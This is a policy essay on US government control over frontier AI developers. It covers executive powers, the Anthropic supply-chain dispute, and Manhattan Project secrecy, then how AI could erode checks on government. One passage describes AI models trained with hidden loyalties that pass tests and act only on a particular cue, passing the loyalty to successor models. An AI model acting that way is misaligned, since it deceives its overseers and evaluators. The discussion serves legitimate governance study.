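An order taking all the country's frontier computing power would probably fail in court outside a war or a grave emergency. An order taking one or two clusters for a real defence project would have a much better chance. Even the smaller order could delay a rival's training run by several months, and a court might not rule in time to prevent the delay.

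### Procurement, exports and secrecy

A procurement contract is the simplest way for a government to direct AI research, because the contract can specify what a company will train. The company has to consent, and Congress has to supply the money. Losing bidders can protest, but only if they know the contract exists.

The government can impose export controls without a company's consent or new funding. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends chips, software or technical data abroad, and it can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export, so a licensing rule could determine which foreign researchers may work on a model. Congress delegated this authority in 2018 and exempted it from most ordinary judicial review.

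The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a private laboratory's own research generally falls outside it until the laboratory signs a government contract. Officials can then restrict the work to people with security clearances. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees 30 days before starting a special access programme, the most tightly restricted kind of defence project, but it can confine sensitive details to the committees' leaders. This is more notice than most members of Congress had when they funded the wartime atomic project.

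| Power | Must Congress consent? | Who must hear of it? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority contracts | Not while the DPA is in force, apart from funding | The supplier | Yes, but the Act leaves much to the president's judgement |
| Allocation | Not while the DPA is in force, apart from any funding | The companies concerned | Yes, and a broad order would face strong objections |
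| Demands for information | Not while the DPA is in force | The company | Yes, for instance when a company resists a subpoena |
| Title III support | Yes, through appropriations | The banking committees, unless the president waives notice | Rarely, since few people could show that it harmed them |
| Procurement | Yes, through appropriations | Bidders, except for secret work | Yes, mainly when a losing bidder protests |
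| Export controls | No | The company or the public | Only narrowly, mainly on constitutional grounds |
| Classification | No | The defence committees, for special access programmes | Rarely, because judges defer to the executive |
| Supply-chain designation | No | The company and congressional committees | Yes, as Anthropic's two lawsuits show |

Winter and Bullock decline to recommend wider emergency powers, but the president can already do a lot with these eight ordinary powers. Only two of them always need money from Congress, and most of the notice goes to companies or a few committees.

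### Seizure, compensation and money

The main precedent against seizing a laboratory is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), usually called the Steel Seizure case. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened arms production for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. Justice Jackson's concurring opinion added a test that later courts have often used. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

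Jackson's test would make the seizure of an AI laboratory hard to defend. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. A president who seized a laboratory would be claiming a power that Congress chose not to renew. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, but a court would have to read that language very broadly to cover a company that sells mostly to civilians.

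The Steel Seizure case places much weaker limits on government control short of ownership. A valid priority order or export rule rests on a statute, so the president's power is at its greatest when he issues one. Any dispute is then about what the statute allows, and judges often defer to the executive on that question in defence matters.

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The clause does not forbid lawful takings, and the owner usually gets money afterwards rather than a court order stopping the taking. In 1951, in *United States v. Pewee Coal*, the Supreme Court made the government pay a mining company for losses it caused while running the company's mine during a wartime labour dispute. Compensation for taking a leading AI developer could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which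 strongly deters the government in practice. The government would owe much less compensation if it used a priority contract at a fair price.

Congress's power over spending is a firmer limit, because the Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation. The autumn 2026 stopgap law, for example, prevents the Defense Department from using its funds to start new programmes or sign multiyear contracts unless the law specifically allows them, according to a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. The department could not have used that money for a crash AGI project in October or November, but it could have expanded work inside an existing programme. Congress also has less control over orders whose cost falls on companies, such as one that forbids a training run or changes who may work on it, because they cost the Treasury almost nothing.

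### The Department of War and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows how the executive uses some of these powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

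In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace these limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

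Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

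The formal designation followed on 3 March. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It relied on two procurement statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the defence code requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

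Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* gave the company temporary relief in March, and she ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing before penalizing it, and misused section 3252. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose such broad penalties on a supplier for criticizing it.

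The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict" and the relatively limited financial harm to one company, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" the product, whatever its motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he also rejected the retaliation claim because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

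The two courts also viewed Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin found that the company had no access to the model once the military had installed it, and could not enforce its terms of use by technical means. Katsas focused on what Anthropic could build into the model beforehand. Both can be right, since a supplier that can't control a model after installation can still train it beforehand to refuse. But if ordinary safety training counts as manipulation, the 2018 Act could apply to every AI developer. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

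On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to grant the request because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

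Congress left the matter to the courts. The annual defence bill was the obvious place to set rules for military AI contracts. The House passed its version in July, but the Senate lacked the votes to begin debate on its version, and in late October AI was still among the issues negotiators had to settle, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A separate Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That bill would give the government more information but would not decide which uses a supplier may refuse.

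### Exclusion is not command

The dispute is good evidence that the executive can punish a frontier developer quickly. The government-wide ban came three days after the ultimatum, while Anthropic waited a month for temporary relief and six months for a full ruling. Courts did review the government's actions, but the result depended partly on which statute the secretary had used. Lin also relied heavily on what officials had said and done in public, including Hegseth's threat to invoke the DPA. A more careful administration could take the same steps and leave a judge much less evidence of retaliation.

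The dispute is weaker evidence that the executive can make a developer build what it wants. Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court decided whether the Act could force a company to drop its terms of use, let alone train a new model. The government pushed Anthropic away instead of taking charge of its research, and no state-led project resulted. The pressure also didn't make Anthropic accept the disputed term. The department kept negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with the company's newer model, Mythos. The government would probably have more leverage over a smaller developer, or one that depended on defence revenue.

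The department had a democratic argument, since elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for military decisions. But a contract for "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, and the executive branch is usually the first to judge what that law permits. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, Congress would have to write into law the limits he wanted to keep by contract.

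## What the atomic programme shows about secrecy and legislatures

The Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission both took as a precedent, is the best-known American state project that Congress funded without knowing what the money was for. The executive branch spent about two billion dollars on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Congress never passed a law to set up the project.

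### Paying for the bomb

The government's first spending on the atomic programme was 6,000 dollars in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history. By the end of 1942, President Roosevelt had approved full-scale plants to make bomb material. *The Manhattan Project* concludes that no single decision created the programme, so there was no obvious moment for Congress to debate it. The army took over the work partly because it could keep secrets and partly because its Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. The move also gave the project access to a large military budget.

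Robert Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described how the War Department funded the atomic project. As the department's under secretary, he took funds that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers, and more from "Expediting Production", an account he supervised. When the department asked for new appropriations, its witnesses told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project was one reason the totals were so large, but they described it only in general terms.

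By 1944 this was no longer enough. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, describes her research on the episode in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Officials feared that Germany was ahead and wanted 800 million dollars specifically for the bomb. They told seven or eight members of Congress what it was for and asked them to hide the money and discourage questions. One senator got a call an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, had never heard of nuclear fission. The money went into a military spending bill under "expediting production", and Edmondson found no sign in the record of the floor debates that anyone asked about it.

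The constitutional rule against spending without an appropriation offered no protection here, because Congress had appropriated the money, though most members didn't know what it was for. In February 1945 the department ran short again and asked another House subcommittee to let it move funds into the same account. Patterson reports that officials said the project was vital to winning the war and had already cost 1.2 billion dollars. They refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

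| When | Who | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | Vice-President Henry Wallace | How the research was organized, as a member of its top policy group |
| June 1943 | Senator Harry Truman | That a site his committee was asking about was secret |
| 1944 | Seven or eight members of Congress | That the army was building an atomic bomb |
| February 1945 | A House appropriations subcommittee | The cost so far, but not the purpose |
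| April 1945 | President Truman | That the project existed, and then its history and timetable |
| August 1945 | The rest of Congress and the public | That the United States had used the bomb |

### The legislators who asked

Truman made his name in the Senate by leading a committee that investigated waste in defence work. In June 1943 the committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was preparing to make plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility, and told him that he did not need to know more. Patterson recalls that the committee at one point decided to visit Pasco and the War Department refused to allow it.

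Truman became vice-president in January 1945, and still nobody told him about the project. His predecessor, Wallace, had known a good deal. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* places him at a policy meeting about it in December 1941. Access therefore depended on Roosevelt's trust rather than the line of succession. Truman learned that the project existed when Roosevelt died on 12 April. He got his first full account on 25 April, about fifteen weeks before Hiroshima, from Stimson and Groves, who were running it. Groves had set out the case in a memorandum to Stimson two days earlier, beginning with the bomb's promise as a decisive weapon that would save American lives and money.

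Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to put off. He had heard stories of waste and wanted to inspect the plants. Patterson talked him out of it in early 1944, but a year later Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being". Engel eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Groves later wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson warns against believing everything Groves said, and she found no record of Engel's own opinion.

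Congress was partly responsible for its own ignorance. Its leaders agreed to hide the money, and Truman stopped asking when Stimson told him to. They had a respectable reason, since the country was at war and briefing all 531 members would have made a leak more likely. But Patterson suggested that congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to see the main plants. If such a visit was safe in February 1945, it was probably safe a year earlier, when there was more time to act on what the visitors found.

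The few legislators who knew about the programme could not check what officials told them. The government's main argument for haste was the threat of a German bomb, but Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* points out that Germany had abandoned its effort by the time the American one gathered momentum. American intelligence may not have known this in early 1944, but a legislator who couldn't consult his own staff had no way to ask how good the evidence was, or to ask again when it changed.

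Secrecy also kept the atomic programme from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. When Truman hinted at a new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, according to the Department of Energy. Steven Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, notes that the programme led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. He considers the programme a template for later secret programmes, which had hidden budgets and gave Congress minimal notice.

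### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Hiroshima ended the secrecy about the bomb's existence, and Congress moved quickly to decide who would control atomic energy. The War Department was better prepared, since Stimson had asked Truman in May 1945 for a committee to plan postwar policy, and the department had a finished bill by early October. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of congressional oversight, describes the contest that followed. The department's bill, called May-Johnson after its sponsors, would have created a powerful commission under strong military influence. The administration planned to send it through the House and Senate military affairs committees, which worked smoothly with the department.

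The Senate defeated this plan through a procedural fight. Several senators objected that sending the bill to the military affairs committee would imply that atomic energy was only for war. Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. Supporters of civilian control could now hold hearings and draft their own bill there. Many atomic scientists campaigned for civilian control, and Truman eventually backed it too. He signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

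The Act put five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president, in charge of an Atomic Energy Commission. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) describes its unusual powers. The government owned every reactor and production plant, and the Commission controlled all the technical information and could hire outside the civil service rules. Private corporations ran many of its plants and laboratories under contract, as they had for the army. The military kept a formal liaison committee, and military work took the largest part of the Commission's budget and attention for the next two decades.

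The Act also made almost all information about atomic weapons, and about the production and use of their nuclear material, "restricted data" from the moment it came into existence. It stayed secret until the Commission released it, whereas other government information is ordinarily protected only if an official decides that it needs to be. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret", and the rule appears to cover the ideas of a private scientist who has never worked for the government.

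The courts have never settled whether the Atomic Energy Act violates freedom of speech when it restricts nuclear weapons information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

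### Did the Joint Committee control the Commission?

The Act set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both chambers, to oversee the Commission. This gave Congress much stronger oversight than it had in 1944. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee alone handled legislation on atomic energy. The Congressional Research Service calls it one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. According to Power Magazine, the Senate also gave it influence over funding in 1951 by letting three of its members sit with the appropriations committee on atomic matters. House appropriators were less willing to give the committee a role in their decisions.

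Judged by the conditions of democratic control, the committee had knowledge, could demand reasons and could impose consequences, often in time to matter. Not all of this power came from the Act. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of its growth to the members' personalities and to circumstances, so a legislature that copied the statute might get a much weaker committee.

The Joint Committee often used its power to urge the Commission on. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Commission had to decide whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Its advisory committee of leading scientists recommended against an all-out effort, but the Joint Committee strongly supported one, and Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. The Joint Committee also helped save the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. A scholar quoted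 by the Congressional Research Service credits it with nearly every development in civilian nuclear power, and a Stanford University catalogue also describes its role in encouraging peaceful uses as significant.

Elected legislators may want more weapons and more reactors, and a committee that pushes a reluctant agency is not its captive, so the Joint Committee's advocacy does not prove that control had failed. The problem was that the rest of Congress could not judge whether the committee was right. Other committees had no access to the restricted data, and the Joint Committee guarded that monopoly. On the hydrogen bomb, most members could not examine the scientists' objections or compare them with the committee's reasons. The 18 members who could do so also had a personal interest in the programme's growth, since their importance grew with it.

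The committee's record on nuclear fallout is more favourable. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat, and several of the crew needed hospital treatment. The committee held hearings on fallout in 1955 and 1957. Buck credits the 1957 hearings with revealing for the first time the extent of the Commission's radiation research, which covered more than 300 projects. The public learned important information that the Commission had not volunteered, but only after an accident had forced attention to fallout.

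The Commission also had a second conflict of interest, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors and made the Commission responsible for licensing them while it was still promoting the industry. In 1961 the Commission separated its regulatory staff from the staff that ran its programmes, and two years later it moved the regulators to another town, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the *Calvert Cliffs* case that the Commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of new plants. The plaintiffs relied on a general environmental law and needed no access to weapons secrets.

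Congress abolished the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while weapons and energy research went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The Joint Committee lasted until 1977, when *Public Law 95-110* divided its work among the ordinary committees of each chamber and gave them its files. Those committees also inherited its right to be "fully and currently informed", and the law required any agency to supply the information on nuclear energy that they requested. More legislators could now ask questions, but no single committee had the Joint Committee's concentration of expertise and power.

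### How far the comparison applies to AI

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former Pentagon AI chief, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model for large state projects. They estimate that each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year. Apollo was public and under civilian leadership, even though it was a race against the Soviet Union, so neither high cost nor foreign rivalry forces a government to hide a project from its legislature. But the US could announce Apollo's goal without revealing the rocket designs, whereas a government that sees AGI mainly as a weapon may want to hide how close it is to building it.

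AI also differs from the wartime atomic programme because private companies already have the technology. In 1942 the government had to create an industry, and it could decide from the start what each contractor knew. Today thousands of employees, investors and suppliers know how companies train frontier models. Congress could call them as witnesses, and it would be hard to miss if leading researchers suddenly moved into secret work. Chessen and Martell think that knowledge of AI has spread too far for anyone to contain it. All of this makes a project's existence much harder to hide, though companies that depend on government contracts may not want to discuss one.

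The atomic plants were conspicuous, but officials still concealed their purpose. Patterson counted 120,000 people working at them, members of Congress heard about them from constituents, and Engel and Truman asked questions because they could see that something large was going on. The size of AI computing sites may therefore be only a limited safeguard. A large data centre needs land, power lines and cooling, and neighbours and satellites can see it. But its purpose would in one respect be easier to conceal, because a building that trains a secret military model can look exactly like one that runs a public chatbot.

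Mass civilian use is probably the most important difference between AI and atomic energy. Before Hiroshima, almost nobody outside the project had any experience of atomic energy. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI, and legislators can try it themselves. They have reasons to hold hearings on its effects on jobs, schools and crime even if they know nothing of any secret programme. Congress could therefore build general expertise before a state project began, which it had no chance to do in 1942.

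Classification could undo much of this advantage. A government could contract with a company for a more capable model and classify the work, while the company kept selling weaker models to the public. People would then know little about the most important system, even if they knew a great deal about AI in general. Nuclear technology developed in roughly this way. The Atomic Energy Commission had declassified most of its literature on reactors by 1955, and a civilian power industry grew while weapon designs stayed secret.

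Extending the born-secret rule to AI would be difficult. Nuclear secrecy covers a fairly narrow field tied to particular materials and weapons, but the mathematics and software behind a frontier model are also used in ordinary products. Any definition of a secret model could also go out of date, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 did. Congress would have to pass a new law to apply the rule to laboratories with no government contract, and that would at least require a public debate, whereas the government could contract for one secret model without such a debate.

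Some members of Congress and congressional staff told Edmondson that a secret as big as the bomb could not be kept today, because somebody would rush to tell the press. She is less sure, because few members would learn of it and she finds that senior members of the national security committees tend to keep secrets. She also notes that the budget still contains hidden spending on intelligence.

A government can buy the same model that everyone else uses and keep only its application secret, as military and intelligence agencies already do with some of their AI. A senator might use that model every day to summarize letters from constituents without knowing that an intelligence agency was using it to search their private messages.

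## How advanced AI could weaken the checks on a government

Congress knew little about the wartime atomic programme, but the programme still needed 120,000 people, any of whom could have resigned, worked slowly or talked to a reporter. A state-led AI project might need far fewer people, and the systems it built might let the rest of the government manage with fewer too. That could make the project harder to hold to account than an ordinary secret programme. Some of the difficulty comes from systems that agencies already use. The more alarming scenarios depend on AI that can do most of the work of officials and soldiers, which no current system can.

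### Rulers who need other people

A president who wanted to ignore a court ruling or cancel an election would need lawyers to draft the orders, police officers to make arrests, soldiers to control the streets, technicians to keep the networks running and taxpayers to pay for everything. One refusal rarely stops a government, but a leader who expects many refusals may never give the order. Formal checks also depend on people's cooperation. A court has no army, so its judgment against a president takes effect only if officials obey it.

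Suppose a president wants to use tax records to find out who attended a protest. If the work takes two hundred analysts, some will probably think it unlawful, and one may tell a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. If an AI system can match the records overnight, the president needs only a few people to run it, and it is much easier to find a few loyal people than two hundred.

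The same dependence may help explain why governments look after their populations. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that industrial countries built pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance to stave off revolution. In his view, capital, skilled people and labour have depended on each other throughout history, and AI and humanoid robots could end that. A country's output and military strength would then no longer depend on its population, so elites would have a reason to undo those reforms, and a general strike would do them little harm. Carvalho mentions the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat the best swordsmen. AI could instead make ordinary conscripts less useful to the state.

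Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences, and describes a mechanism without estimating its probability. Dependence on citizens is only one reason governments obey the law. Norway has remained a democracy even though oil made its government less reliant on taxpayers. But Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, and its government still needed people to serve as police officers, soldiers and civil servants.

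People who refuse orders can also obstruct democracy. An army that rejects lawful orders from a newly elected president endangers the constitution, and obedient machines would make that president safer. Developers could try to train systems to carry out lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may discourage suppliers from doing so.

### AI-enabled coups

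*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to a small group that seizes power illegally. The group might be generals, company executives, or an elected leader and a few allies who remove the limits on the leader's office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors: AI systems loyal to individuals, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities.

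A head of government could openly insist that military AI obey them personally in every case, and defend this as a way of keeping machines under human command. American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution as well as to obey the president. An AI system built only to obey the president would carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one.

A hidden loyalty is harder to deal with, because the officials who approve and buy the system do not know about it. An engineer, an executive or a foreign spy with access to the training process could produce a model that passes its tests and acts on that loyalty only in a particular situation. If developers used that model to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

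Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even if every system always follows instructions. A dozen people might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and courts, rival parties and the rest of the army might be unable to counter it. A secret state-led project would create much of this exclusivity by design, because secrecy limits who can use the strongest system and who knows what it can do.

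Today's systems meet only part of this description. Developers can already train a model to behave differently when given a particular cue, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed some skill at hacking. But the break-ins also showed that AI companies did not fully control their agents, and a plotter needs systems that obey reliably. The plotter would also need machines that can hold buildings and streets, or soldiers willing to do it. Hacking a communications network might confuse opponents for a day without making them accept a new government. Much would depend on how good the opponents' AI was, so a modest system that only the plotter had could be more dangerous than a powerful one in wide use.

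### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a problem that can arise with existing AI. She was a White House lawyer and deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's page on her book, *The Double Black Box*. In an earlier Just Security essay, also titled *The Double Black Box*, she calls national security decision-making a black box because classification hides it and outsiders struggle to check it. Congress has few expert staff, and courts usually defer to the executive. Many AI systems are also black boxes, because neither users nor programmers can generally trace how the system reached a result. When a classified programme relies on such a system, overseers who gain access to the programme may still not understand its decisions.

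The Defense Department already uses AI to pick out threatening activity, and potentially targets, from thousands of hours of drone footage. Suppose such a system marks a truck as hostile and an officer orders a strike that kills a family. If a human analyst had made the mistake, a congressional investigator with the right clearance could ask why, and might learn that the analyst had confused two roads. With the AI system, the investigator may get only a probability score. Secrecy normally keeps explanations from the public, but here even the people inside the programme may not know why the system marked the truck as hostile.

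Government lawyers face a similar difficulty before anything goes wrong. In *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her 2025 book, Deeks points out that they may be unable to trace the data behind a system, especially one from a contractor. They then can't tell whether an agency collected some of it without a required warrant. They may also have to decide whether a law that assumes a person will make a judgement allows a machine to make it. Engineers gain influence, because their choices about what a system should prioritize shape how it applies the rules. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and so misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance.

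In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a book review, Patel (2025) explains that members of Congress may never hear that AI contributed to a weapon's failure or to an important intelligence report, so they cannot tell which incidents to investigate. She adds that laws requiring the executive to notify Congress fit AI badly because they are designed for separate events, such as a covert operation, whereas a system that supports commanders may run day and night. A committee could not read a notice about every output, and it would learn very little from a single notice that the system exists.

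AI also makes responsibility harder to assign. After an American drone strike, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. An investigator who did know would still have to divide the blame for an AI error among the operator, the agency, the contractor and the engineers, and US freedom of information law does not apply to contractors. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". She also suspects that AI will weaken informal checks such as leaks and disputes between agencies. That would fit the argument about dependence, since fewer people would be involved in an operation and able to object to it.

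These problems can arise without bad intentions. Deeks stresses that secrecy can make honest officials sloppy and encourage groupthink. The argument's implied contrast between AI and human judgement is weaker, because people also give poor or invented reasons for their actions. An auditor can run an AI system on ten thousand test cases, changing one detail at a time to see which details alter the result, which nobody can do with a human analyst. Such tests can reveal a pattern of errors that interviews would miss, though they won't fully explain a single decision.

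The auditor would need the system, realistic data and permission, and the agency controls all three. Secrecy is therefore probably the more serious half of the problem, and the half a government can choose to change. Patel notes that Congress has required the executive to review important opinions of the foreign surveillance court for release. The public has learned from the released opinions how some secret programmes worked and whether agencies followed the rules.

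Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI. In a secret project to build frontier AI, the same small group might choose the training goals, test the finished system and explain the results to Congress. Independent researchers could test a public model and dispute its developer's claims, but they would have no access to a secret one.

### One project or several

Competition between developers makes it harder for any one group to keep the strongest AI to itself, and a centralized project would remove that obstacle. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western AGI project, Hadshar and Davidson compared one project with several in terms of racing, security and the concentration of power.

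A merger would largely end the race between Western developers, though teams inside the project might still compete. The gain could be small, because regulation could restrain a race among several companies, and rivals sometimes improve safety by examining each other's systems or by publishing safety research to look more responsible.

The effect of a centralized project on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead, which would allow more time for the safety pauses that Aschenbrenner wants. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. A centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it awkward to pause, even with time to spare.

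Centralization could also make security better or worse. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more attractive target, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. Hadshar and Davidson think centralization is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has ample resources and would want the model weights even more. They see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several laboratories, though they acknowledge they are not security experts.

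They are more confident that one project would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would gather more resources, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct, including a hidden loyalty. It would face no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because several projects would have to share one president's attention.

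A government could limit this power, for example by letting companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. Competing companies have to sell access to survive, but a monopoly would do so only while the policy remained in place.

On balance, they think a single project would probably be harmful, mainly because of this concentration of power, but they consider the question very unclear and present their work as a rough research note. They could be wrong if good security is possible for only one project, if regulation fails to restrain several companies, or if China cannot speed up. Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a project that could slow down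 when necessary.

Five laboratories that all took orders from the same president would still give voters little protection, and a private monopoly would have many of the faults of a public one. Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise a similar worry about democracy, starting from the military case for a race. They argue that anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence could decide a war should fear the race. A rival with the same belief might attack before the project could finish, and haste would make the developers more likely to lose control of the system. If the project succeeded, the people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their own legislature, courts and citizens as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman therefore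 favour international cooperation, because they think each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

This argument is strongest if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of the race expect. If it brought only a modest military advantage, the case for racing would be weaker and the danger at home smaller, though still perhaps considerable. A government needs far less power to dominate its own citizens than to defeat a nuclear-armed state, so AI that could never win a war against China might still be able to monitor every critic of the president.

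### Elected governments and private companies

Private control of such systems would not be democratic either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen after an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI helps build better AI. The first AGI project might get so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. If a private company ran the project, the system would by default answer to the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Corporate rules were not designed or tested for controlling political power. The chief executive might outwit the board, or ignore it once the system worked. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would have the final say, and they probably represent a small part of society.

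An elected government has a much better claim to this kind of power. Voters chose it and can replace it, whereas they cannot dismiss a founder whose shares carry special voting rights. In the United States, most constitutional rights also bind only the government, not private companies. If a public agency cut a citizen off from an essential AI service, the citizen might have a constitutional right to a hearing, while a company's customer would usually have to rely on the contract and consumer law. Carvalho warns that the AI industry could become powerful enough to deny critical software to firms it dislikes, or to whole countries, with an effect like a national strike.

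Voters still have some say over a private developer, because Congress can regulate it. But legislators first have to find out what the company has built, and the company can protect trade secrets and hire lobbyists. If Congress funded a public project, it could require regular reports as a condition of funding and replace the project's leaders by changing the law. These would be major advantages, unless the project's secrecy kept Congress from using them.

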